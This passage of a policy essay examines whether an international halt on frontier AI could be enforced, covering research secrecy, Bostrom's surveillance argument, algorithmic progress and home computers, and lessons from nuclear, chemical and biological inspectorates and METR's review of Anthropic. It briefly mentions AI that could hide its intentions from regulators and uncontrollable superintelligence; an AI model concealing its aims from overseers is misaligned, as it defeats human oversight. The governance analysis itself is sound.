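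A ban on anything that might improve general AI would avoid such mistakes, but it would cover much of computer science. It would also be hard to defend in court, since researchers would not know in advance what was illegal. The flexibility that Scher and colleagues want for the Research Controls division would add to this uncertainty.

Secrecy has sometimes slowed dangerous research. Mark and Scher describe how physicists in the United States, led by Leo Szilard, held back several papers from publication in 1940. One of them showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Szilard's colleagues were a small group who feared a Nazi bomb and chose to keep quiet. Most AI researchers work for private companies on products that people want, and many do not think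 their work is dangerous. Scher himself makes a similar point about the nuclear comparison in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*

Later attempts at secrecy were less successful. Soviet spies obtained the design of the American atomic bomb before the first test. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. During the *Progressive* case, a researcher found a report on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified it by mistake.

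Nuclear weapons spread slowly despite these failures, largely because uranium and plutonium are hard to produce. The MIRI agreement's chip controls are supposed to create a similar barrier. But a good enough algorithm could greatly reduce the number of chips a project needs, whereas someone with a leaked bomb design still needs uranium or plutonium. A research ban would therefore have to keep secrets better than the nuclear one did.

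Cryptography is a closer comparison, because it also consists of ideas that anyone with a computer can use. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, discovered how two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ kept the discovery secret, but American researchers published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. The United States continued to restrict exports of strong encryption until the late 1990s, when programmers around the world were already writing their own. Governments delayed the use of encryption but failed to control the knowledge.

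Plan A is also pessimistic about secrecy. It guesses that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to covert projects if companies published their research. If researchers worked in guarded sites but could go home, the figure would be 47%, because people remember what they learn. To reduce it to 14%, governments would have to stop researchers and auditors from leaving or communicating with anyone outside. These are rough guesses, and the paper says they do not come from security experts, but they suggest that even confining scientists would not keep every idea secret.

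Plan A would instead let everyone see the research and ban particular methods that the two governments agreed were dangerous. This would make the officials' job easier, because outside experts could help them recognise a dangerous method and the public could check their reasons for banning it. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as the main way governments would decide on rules. The drawback is that a covert project would often have read about a method before governments banned it. Governments could stop companies from using the method in monitored data centres but not in hidden ones.

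American officials might also be too slow. Congress would probably have to pass a new law, since Mark and Scher find that no agency has the authority to classify AI research or restrict open models. Under the usual procedure, the White House can then review a proposed rule for 90 days, the public gets at least 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. If algorithms improve as fast as MIRI assumes, the computing power needed for a given ability would fall by about half in those seven or eight months. Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, but researchers would then lose their chance to object before a rule took effect.

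Watching researchers will also reveal less as AI does more of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote that, in August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem capable of contributing much to the creation of superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the research at leading AI companies. Interviewers could ask scientists what they had told the models to investigate, but inspectors would need to see the requests to check the answers. That would bring back the privacy problems of monitoring inference, and it would not work for models that people run on their own computers.

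## Extending controls to ordinary computers and people

A regime that monitors only data centres can work as long as dangerous AI needs a data centre. Critics argue that better algorithms and cheaper chips will eventually let people train dangerous models at home, and that governments will then have to either abandon the regime or monitor everyone. Defenders think the regime could achieve its purpose before then, or delay the point at which home training becomes possible.

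### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed), and none has been black (a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it). He hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing and global cooperation. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade.

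Bostrom illustrates this by imagining that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments might have banned nuclear physics, but students would have guessed the reason and the secret would have spread. Once a few cities had been destroyed, governments would have confiscated glass and batteries, paid informers and raided homes. He calls this the optimistic version; in the pessimistic one, society breaks down into nuclear civil wars.

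The case for preventive policing is that a very small number of people could destroy whole cities, and punishing them afterwards would not undo the damage. If one person in a million were willing to use a weapon that could do this, the world would have about 8,000 such people, and police who stopped 99.9% of them would still miss eight.

To show what prevention might involve, Bostrom describes a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear around the neck. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He writes that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world GDP.

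Bostrom chose the tag's Orwellian name deliberately, and his argument is conditional. If a technology lets individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with easily available materials, general protection against it would require worldwide surveillance, perhaps before anyone invents it. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Critics often treat the tag as his proposal. This misreading is understandable because the paper's summary of policy implications states the need for surveillance bluntly.

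Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, help an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unconventional. He adds that a world government could become remote and sluggish, and that if a bad ideology captured it, no rival country would be left to show a better way.

The paper also supports narrower controls. To reduce the risk from engineered viruses, Bostrom suggests monitoring the staff of some laboratories and having a few closely watched companies make DNA to order, so that customers don't need their own machines. Monitoring data centres is similar, and would have to become something like the freedom tag only if individuals could build dangerous AI cheaply. AI would then be worse than Bostrom's bombs in one respect, because if MIRI is right that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, even a well-meaning hobbyist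 could cause a disaster.

### Barnett's argument against an indefinite pause

Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, argues that dangerous AI will eventually become that cheap. Based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, he suggests that about 10^24 operations should one day be enough to train human-level AI. In 2023, that much computing cost around $1 million. MIRI would cap training runs at the same 10^24 operations, so on Barnett's estimate a legal run could eventually produce human-level AI.

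The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. Barnett calculates that even if a ban on chipmaking raised prices by 1,000%, continued progress in hardware could cancel the increase within about a decade. He expects algorithms to be even harder to hold back, because people improve them through small experiments and share the results online. Stopping these activities would mean policing what most people consider free speech.

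Countries would also be tempted to break the agreement, since AI could make them enormously rich. Barnett points out that governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, although a tax haven gains much less from refusing to cooperate than an AI developer would. He concludes, while admitting uncertainty, that sustaining a pause for more than a few decades may require a global police state.

One reader replied that countries would abandon a pause rather than accept such a state. This is plausible, at least for democracies, but the pause would then fail. The related essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argues both that a global pause probably would not achieve its goals and that enforcing one would risk permanent tyranny. Each outcome makes the other less likely, so defenders of a pause do not have to give both objections full weight.

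Other readers said a moratorium could let experts approve particular kinds of AI after showing them to be safe. This would reduce the drawbacks of a pause, but the pause would still need enforcement. One supporter of this idea wanted permanent restrictions on AI that is not provably safe.

### How soon a home computer would be enough

Scher and colleagues would let people keep 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Those chips would need about five years to train a model with 10^24 operations. If the number of operations needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls 243-fold (3^5) in five years, and the same 16 chips could then train an equally capable model in about a week. To keep the same level of protection, governments would have to cut the allowance to one H100 after two and a half years, and to a fifteenth of an H100 after five.

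The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and later estimates vary widely. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the rate was about fourfold. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from December 2025, examines models from 2023 to 2025 and gives a range of 16-fold to 60-fold, depending on how he averages the results. For 2026, Astral Codex Ten reports that the price of running AI falls by 98% a year, but that figure partly reflects cheaper chips and does not measure the cost of training.

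*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found much slower progress for small models. Most of the gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods that help far more at large scale. For small models, the paper could account for less than a hundredfold improvement over that period, or about 1.5-fold a year.

These estimates measure different things. Scher estimated how little computing power a developer would need to match an ability that other models already had. That developer can train on the answers of stronger models, which helps it catch up with them but helps much less in surpassing them. Gundlach's figure may be a better guide to home computers, because they work at a small scale.

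The result depends heavily on the rate. After five years at 1.5-fold, the 16 H100s would still need about eight months to match a run of 10^24 operations, compared with less than two days at fourfold and about two and a half minutes at 16-fold. The last result is a good reason to doubt that a rate measured over two years would continue for five.

Owning sixteen H100s is still unusual and expensive, so the next table is based on a home computer with one-thirtieth the useful speed of a single H100. Running continuously for a year, it could perform about 4 × 10^20 operations. The table shows how long algorithms would have to improve before that was enough to train a dangerous model. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model would need with today's algorithms, so the table includes results for both MIRI's limit and a figure 10,000 times higher.

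| Yearly fall in operations needed | Dangerous model needs 10^24 operations today | Dangerous model needs 10^28 operations today |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 19 years | 42 years |
| 2-fold | 11 years | 25 years |
| 3-fold | 7 years | 15 years |
| 4-fold | 6 years | 12 years |
| 16-fold | 3 years | 6 years |

The 10^24 column is probably too pessimistic, since people already use models trained with more computation than that, such as DeepSeek-R1, without a catastrophe. Faster home computers would shorten all these times, but a home computer might not have enough memory to train a large model, however long it ran.

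### Slowing the algorithms

MIRI would restrict research to slow this progress, because it does not want governments to monitor home computers even if they could. Even imperfect restrictions could help a lot. If they reduced the rate from threefold to 1.5-fold, a home computer would need 42 years instead of 15 to train the 10^28 model. Some defenders think that stopping investment by large companies would achieve most of this slowdown, since few independent researchers can afford to test their ideas at scale. Gundlach's findings partly support this view, because methods that work best in large models are hard to develop on small ones. But restrictions that only slow research cannot protect an indefinite halt.

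A sudden discovery that let AI work with far less computing could also defeat these controls. In *AI 2040 Plan A*, an online discussion of the plan, one reader objected to the idea that restricting giant data centres is enough to prevent extinction. Another thought the danger from small laboratories was low because roughly 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* says such discoveries have been rare and asks why Plan A would make them more common. One possible reason is that Plan A requires companies to publish their research, which would give far more people the material for such a discovery.

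*Additional research for Plan A*, by the plan's own team, suggests a version that would limit AI mainly by limiting computing power and rely less on controlling algorithms, partly because governments could enforce it more easily. That would make the data centres easier to manage, but home computers would still become more useful as algorithms improved.

### Ending the regime in time

The second answer in AI 2040's *Plan A* is to finish before home computers become dangerous. In the scenario, the United States and China reach their deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *Plan A*, told Rodriguez and Cox in August 2026 that the first principle was to buy time, so that AI would progress steadily each year instead of explosively.

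If a dangerous model needs 10^28 operations today, eleven years is short enough to avoid the problem at a threefold rate. People could still build an unsafe AI at home after 2040, but the planners are relying on having trustworthy AI by then, which could help defend against it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building enforcement of AI rules into chips, makes a more general version of this argument. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the largest developers should stay ahead and can use their AI to protect everyone else. Governments would then need to control only the most advanced AI at any given time, and could renegotiate the thresholds as AI improved. According to the report, home computers are unlikely ever to be able to train models close to the most advanced of their day.

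This argument suits Plan A better than the MIRI agreement, because Plan A lets monitored AI advance. The MIRI agreement would halt that progress while hardware outside the regime became more useful. Scher and colleagues also doubt that better defences would be enough, because some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may be much cheaper to carry out than to stop.

It may be hard to end a pause on schedule. Barnett gives the example of Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which was meant to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. He doubts that developers could prove within decades that an AI was not hiding its intentions, if regulators demanded such proof. But scientists quickly lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, so a temporary pause does not always become permanent.

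Restarting could also be dangerous. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains that chips would keep improving during a pause, and companies would use all the improvement at once when the pause ended. Barnett expects this prospect to make governments reluctant to end a long pause. Plan A reduces the problem by raising the limit on AI gradually.

MIRI's agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and they want governments to be ready for a pause lasting decades. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include a record of solving alignment problems over several years. They also suggest that governments may want to deal with mass unemployment and the concentration of power first. Nobody can schedule these achievements, so Barnett's argument applies much more strongly to MIRI's agreement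 than to Plan A.

### Changing phones and computers

A third answer is to change the hardware that people buy. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that training one frontier model (one as advanced as the best available) would require linking 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. Slow connections and small memories make such a network very inefficient. The largest successful training run across multiple sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used AI chips. Scott Alexander concludes that even the Chinese government could not secretly enlist that many devices.

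That may change as algorithms improve. If the world has roughly eight billion phones and computers, 5 to 10% of them is 400 to 800 million. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years 1.6 to 3.3 million devices could train a model as capable as today's best, if the gains carried over to such a network. Criminals have secretly controlled networks of that size. In 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had dismantled one called 911 S5, which had spread to more than 19 million internet addresses. But if algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year, the project would still need more than 50 million devices after five years.

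Plan A considers another way the danger could grow: AI speeds up the economy, and factories make far more phones and computers. If production were heading for about twice its current level, governments would limit it with tradable permits, tax it, require chips that cannot train AI, or combine these measures. Alexander says that at current growth rates, consumer computing power would not double until the mid-2030s. He expects any tax to be brief, because manufacturers would switch to the redesigned chips, which would be exempt.

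A tax or production limit would make computers more expensive without requiring officials to know who bought them or what the buyers did with them, so it would bear little resemblance to a surveillance state. But it would limit only the number of devices, while better algorithms make each device more useful, including the billions that people already own.

Redesigned chips would address the danger more directly. IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* notes that Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some consumer graphics processors. Such limits can be hard to maintain. In 2021 Nvidia restricted how fast some of its gaming cards could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, then accidentally released software that removed the restriction from one model. The following year the mining company NiceHash released software that bypassed the restriction.

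Governments could go further and require powerful chips to run only approved programs. iPhones and game consoles already work roughly this way, and many people hardly notice. But customers can now choose a computer without such restrictions, and a legal requirement would take that choice away. It would also give officials or manufacturers a say over all the software people run on those chips, even if nobody recorded how people used the chips.

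### Which regimes the objection defeats

How long a regime can safely ignore home computers depends on how fast algorithms improve. Suppose again that a dangerous model needs 10^28 operations today and that a home computer has a year to train it. The regime could then safely ignore home computers for ten years if algorithms improved by no more than about 5.5-fold a year. The limit would be 2.3-fold for twenty years and 1.8-fold for thirty. If 10^24 operations were already enough, the limits would fall to 2.2-fold for ten years and 1.5-fold for twenty.

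The objection therefore fails against an eleven-year deal if progress continues at the threefold rate and the higher estimate of the danger is right. At the 16-fold rate, it would succeed even against that deal. It succeeds against a halt of several decades at the threefold rate on either estimate, unless research restrictions slow progress dramatically or redesigned chips work. Governments would then have to choose between abandoning the halt and controlling what people do with their own computers.

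## Staffing and running an international inspectorate

A regime that ignored home computers would still have to send inspectors into data centres in countries that distrust one another. Governments already run inspectorates for nuclear and chemical weapons, but the members of the Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed to set one up. The table gives rough recent figures.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
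|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) | A support unit at the UN in Geneva |
| Staff | 2,500, including 350 inspectors | 500 | 4 |
| Yearly budget | €384 million | €80–90 million | $2 million |
| Routine access | Declared nuclear sites | Declared weapons sites and chemical plants | None |
| Access elsewhere | Wider access on 24 hours' notice, in countries that accept the Additional Protocol | Any site, if another member demands it | None, though members can complain to the UN Security Council |

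The IAEA's figures come from heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety*. Much of the agency's money pays for work other than inspections, including nuclear safety and cancer treatment.

### Nuclear weapons

The IAEA's routine work is a kind of auditing. Each country declares how much uranium and plutonium it has and where it keeps them. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers, install cameras and check the results against the country's accounts. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is about ten days per facility and 40 per inspector.

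This system failed badly in Iraq. In the 1980s inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre, at Tuwaitha, and found the declared material in order. Meanwhile thousands of Iraqis were working on a secret bomb programme, some of them in other buildings on the same site. They were enriching uranium with calutrons, electromagnetic machines that the United States had abandoned after the Second World War because they were inefficient. The inspectors had no routine right to enter buildings that Iraq had not declared.

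International inspectors discovered Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council let them go anywhere in the country. A defector and American satellite images helped them decide where to look. That June, inspectors photographed lorries carrying calutrons, which are used to enrich uranium, away from a military site while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads.

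The IAEA's member states responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional extra agreement. Countries that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Iran applied it for several years but stopped in February 2021.

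The IAEA has relied on outsiders to learn of secret sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders exposed another at Fordow in 2009. Countries can also reject individual inspectors, as Iran did in 2023 with several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists.

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. If enriched further, that could be enough for about ten bombs, based on the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. The following month, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of one bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month. By November 2026, inspectors had not seen the stockpile for 17 months.

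Some inspections resumed, and in November 2025 the IAEA said inspectors had visited many of the sites that the attacks had spared. But another war began in February 2026, and *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that inspectors inspected only the Bushehr power plant in the quarter before the agency's November board meeting. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to *Iran* (Libnanews, 2026). Iran had declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, when the attacks began.

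The IAEA warns that it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, though this does not prove that Iran has done so. In November, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Iran's deputy foreign minister had said inspectors could not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met.

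The inspectors did their work competently. They had a precise estimate of Iran's stockpile before the war, and they promptly told the world when they could no longer check it. But they could not return without Iran's consent.

AI chips resemble enriched uranium in that few factories can produce them and inspectors can count them, but they are harder to monitor once inspectors lose access. Stored uranium does not change until someone enriches it further, while 1,000 hidden H100s could complete about 18 training runs of 10^24 operations in 17 months. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and find uranium particles long after enrichment stops, but a chip whose memory has been erased holds no comparable trace of a training run from the previous month.

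### Chemical weapons

The OPCW has an excellent record with weapons that countries admit to having. By July 2023, its inspectors had verified the destruction of all the stockpiles members had declared, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. They stayed at the destruction plants throughout the work, and MIRI wants inspectors to have similarly continuous access to AI chips.

Syria shows how much a declaration can leave out. It joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. Yet in April 2017 another sarin attack killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the UN and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible.

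OPCW specialists began questioning Syria's chemical weapons declaration in 2014. A decade later, they had resolved only seven of the 26 issues they had opened, although Syria had amended the declaration many times. After rebels overthrew President Assad in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 sites might have been connected to chemical weapons, far more than his government had declared. The inspectors had known for years that the declaration was incomplete but could not find out what was missing while Assad was in power.

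Any member of the OPCW can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the accused country has no right to refuse. No member has ever used this power. Governments may fear being wrong, revealing their intelligence sources, or being challenged in return. American law also weakens the rule by letting the president block an inspection that might threaten national security and by requiring officials to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses entry. An AI inspectorate would probably have to accept the same conditions in American data centres.

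Chemical plants resemble data centres more closely than uranium stores do. The same equipment can make a pesticide or an ingredient of a nerve agent, just as the same chips can serve customers or train a forbidden model. Most of the plants also belong to private companies with valuable secrets. Chemical companies helped negotiators write the inspection rules. Inspectors can set their instruments to identify only chemicals relevant to the treaty, so they don't learn a company's other recipes. A sealed computer that reports only whether a program is legal works on the same principle.

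The OPCW's chemical inspectors benefit from a list of dangerous substances that changes slowly. An AI inspectorate could check a limit on computing operations in a similar way, but a list of forbidden algorithms would need constant revision. The OPCW would be poorly placed to keep up with such a field because it normally limits staff to seven years of service, which brings in new people but also pushes out experienced ones.

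OPCW inspectors make about 240 industrial inspections a year, and some 5,000 plants are open to inspection, so the average plant is inspected about once every 20 years. Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals get more frequent visits. Intervals this long may be reasonable for a large chemical industry, but a company can train an AI model in a few weeks.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but gives no one the job of inspecting for them. The Soviet Union helped bring the treaty into force and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated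 meat.

Western governments learned how large the programme was when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. American and British experts visited four institutes in January 1991. Ken Alibek, then Biopreparat's deputy head, described in *Biohazard* (1999) how his colleagues hid evidence and used long meals and speeches to shorten the tours. The visitors still left convinced that the programme was military, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992.

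The treaty's members spent over six years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said it would not improve confidence that countries were obeying the treaty and would do little to deter cheats. There are far more legitimate biology laboratories than inspectors could visit, and a small one can produce a dangerous quantity of a pathogen. Mahley also said inspections would put American biodefence programmes and companies' confidential information at risk.

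Mahley's objections, like those to AI monitoring, combined doubts about capacity with fear of intrusion. Supporters of the draft, including America's European allies, thought imperfect inspections would still make cheating riskier. Critics also questioned Washington's motives after *The New York Times* reported that September on secret American biodefence projects, including one that built a model of a Soviet germ bomblet. Some of this work might have been awkward to explain to foreign inspectors.

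Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on new bodies for scientific advice and international assistance. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI verification system that everyone could trust. The next review conference is due by 2027.

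Restrictions on AI research would face many of the same difficulties as the Biological Weapons Convention. Algorithms and model weights, like microbes, can be copied, a few people may be able to do important work, and harmless projects use the same methods as dangerous ones. Limits on large training runs are much easier to inspect. Scher and colleagues' draft includes both kinds of restriction, so a single inspectorate would have to monitor training runs, which resembles nuclear accounting, and look for banned research, which resembles the search for Biopreparat, the secret Soviet bioweapons program.

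### The case for and against an "IAEA for AI"

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made the best-known case for an AI inspectorate. They proposed an international authority, something like the IAEA, for AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits and test whether developers met safety standards. They suggested that companies could start following its likely rules voluntarily, and that tracking computing power and energy use would help.

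Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London think tank, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that AI takes many forms and is much harder to define and control than nuclear material. This is a serious objection to an agency that would oversee all of AI, but it has less force against one that would count chips and measure training runs.

Mauricio Baker, who later led the RAND paper on verification, was more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). He argued that, with certain preparations, verifying AI development that uses thousands of chips could be no harder than verifying nuclear arms control has been. Governments would first need affordable ways to inspect hardware without exposing private data. They would also need to build a partial system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly once they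 were willing. Iraq supports the second point, because the IAEA did not get its stronger protocol until six years after inspectors discovered the calutrons, and AI developers could make a great deal of progress in that time.

### How many visits it takes to catch a cheat

Suppose an AI inspectorate has a list of 1,000 data centres, five of which are breaking the rules, and a visit always exposes a violation. If inspectors choose 100 sites at random, each violator has a 90% chance of avoiding a visit. The chance that all five avoid a visit is about 0.9^5, or 59%, so inspectors have a 41% chance of catching at least one violator. To raise that chance to 95%, they would have to visit about 450 sites.

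Catching a single violator is harder. If only one of the 1,000 sites is cheating, inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it with 100 visits and need 950 visits for a 95% chance. Repeating the visits every year helps catch violations that last for years. If the same five sites cheated for five years, 100 random visits a year would catch at least one of them 93% of the time. But a forbidden training run could be over before the second year's visits began.

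Tips make a large difference. Suppose whistleblowers and intelligence agencies help inspectors shortlist 50 sites, including four of the five violators.

| How inspectors choose sites | Visits | Chance of catching at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100 | 41% |
| At random, but a visit exposes only half of violations | 100 | 23% |
| At random | 450 | 95% |
| At random, plus an independent 30% chance of a reliable tip about each violator | 100, plus visits to follow up tips | 90% |
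| At random from the shortlist | 30 | 98% |

The shortlist also means fewer visits to honest companies. Inspectors making 30 visits from it would go to about 28 innocent sites, compared with almost 450 if they chose sites at random and wanted 95% confidence. Better intelligence therefore reduces the burden of inspection, but the spying or informing behind it may be more intrusive than the visits it replaces.

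A tip can also be wrong. Before the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, UN inspectors checked sites that Western intelligence agencies had suggested and found no banned weapons programmes, and the intelligence turned out to be badly mistaken. Cooperation with spies can damage an inspectorate's reputation too. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used an earlier UN inspection mission in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

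Random visits to declared data centres would not find undeclared ones. Inspectors made this mistake in Iraq, where they checked the declared sites while the bomb programme continued elsewhere. Scher and colleagues would therefore include challenge inspections in the search for undeclared chips. They give particular weight to independent checks by the United States and China, each of which would want its own evidence. These checks would make the regime less dependent on an international agency's staff, but smaller countries would have to trust the two governments' findings.

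### Hiring the inspectors

If an AI inspectorate gave each of 1,000 data centres ten inspection days a year, the IAEA's average per facility, it would need 10,000 inspection days. If each inspector spent 40 days a year in the field, that would take 250 inspectors. Keeping one inspector at a site day and night requires about five people, allowing for shifts and holidays, so 100 sites would need 500 inspectors and 1,000 sites would need 5,000, twice the IAEA's entire staff.

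Governments could afford even 5,000 inspectors. At €200,000 each, including equipment and travel, they would cost €1 billion a year, a small fraction of what the largest technology companies spend on data centres. But international agencies often struggle to get far smaller sums. According to AllMind, IAEA members were about €135 million behind on their contributions in late 2025, more than a third of the agency's yearly budget. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), an appeal for resources, describes a growing inspection workload and continuing budget constraints.

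An inspectorate may find it harder to recruit experts than to raise money. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million, about as much as the OPCW spends in a year. No public agency could compete for those people. Most inspectors would not need their skills, because technicians can count chips, check seals and read power meters. But the inspectorate would also need a smaller group who could recognise a disguised training run or a new method, and its decisions would depend heavily on them.

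Today's AI oversight bodies are small, and none of them has the right to inspect a foreign data centre.

| Body | Staff in 2025 | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | Supervising general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, along with policy and research support |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Testing advanced models and researching their risks |
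| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A few dozen | Testing models and developing standards |

The British institute had a budget of £66 million a year and offered some technical staff salaries of up to about £145,000. It shows that a government can recruit a capable team if it pays well by civil service standards and offers interesting work. But its access to unreleased models depends on agreements with the companies, and evaluating a cooperative company's model is easier than finding a secret one.

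The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose models and fine them. Risse, in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*, reports concerns that the national authorities enforcing other parts of the AI Act will lack the expertise and resources to supervise sophisticated systems. He also describes serious disruption and funding cuts at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the American centre. These bodies have a few hundred staff between them, so they could train the first inspectors but could not staff a full inspectorate. The US export-control bureau's agents are overloaded, so it would have few people to lend.

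### METR's access to Anthropic

An inspectorate also has to learn a company's secrets without giving them to its competitors. In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a California nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's staff drew on internal benchmark scores, figures on training and about 15 interviews with employees. The project took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

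A small team of outsiders concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. So a small outside team can learn enough about a leading AI company to make an informed estimate. At the same pace, investigating ten companies twice a year would take about 550 weeks of work a year, which a dozen people could do. However, the company has to cooperate, and Anthropic's own specialists spent a lot of time helping.

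Readers of the public report have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and that it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR had submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had withheld a few items as too sensitive even before the redactions.

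Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The risk is real, since the evidence concerned which methods were making AI research more productive. Withholding the details also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered without seeing the evidence.

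On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business and technology committee, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that information kept from the public could still be shared with a parliamentary committee.

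A treaty could give inspectors rights that METR did not have, including the right to report to governments without a company's approval, but it would not remove the conflict. METR's researchers do not work for one of Anthropic's competitors, whereas an international team in an American data centre would probably include Chinese inspectors, or at least report to Beijing. If a private company won't show this evidence to a friendly parliament, the US government is unlikely to show it to China.

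Enforcing a limit on operations would require much less sensitive evidence than deciding whether AI was accelerating research dangerously, so secrecy would be less of an obstacle. Plan A's open research would avoid part of the conflict between secrecy and inspection, but it would give everyone the roadmap that McCandlish wants to withhold.

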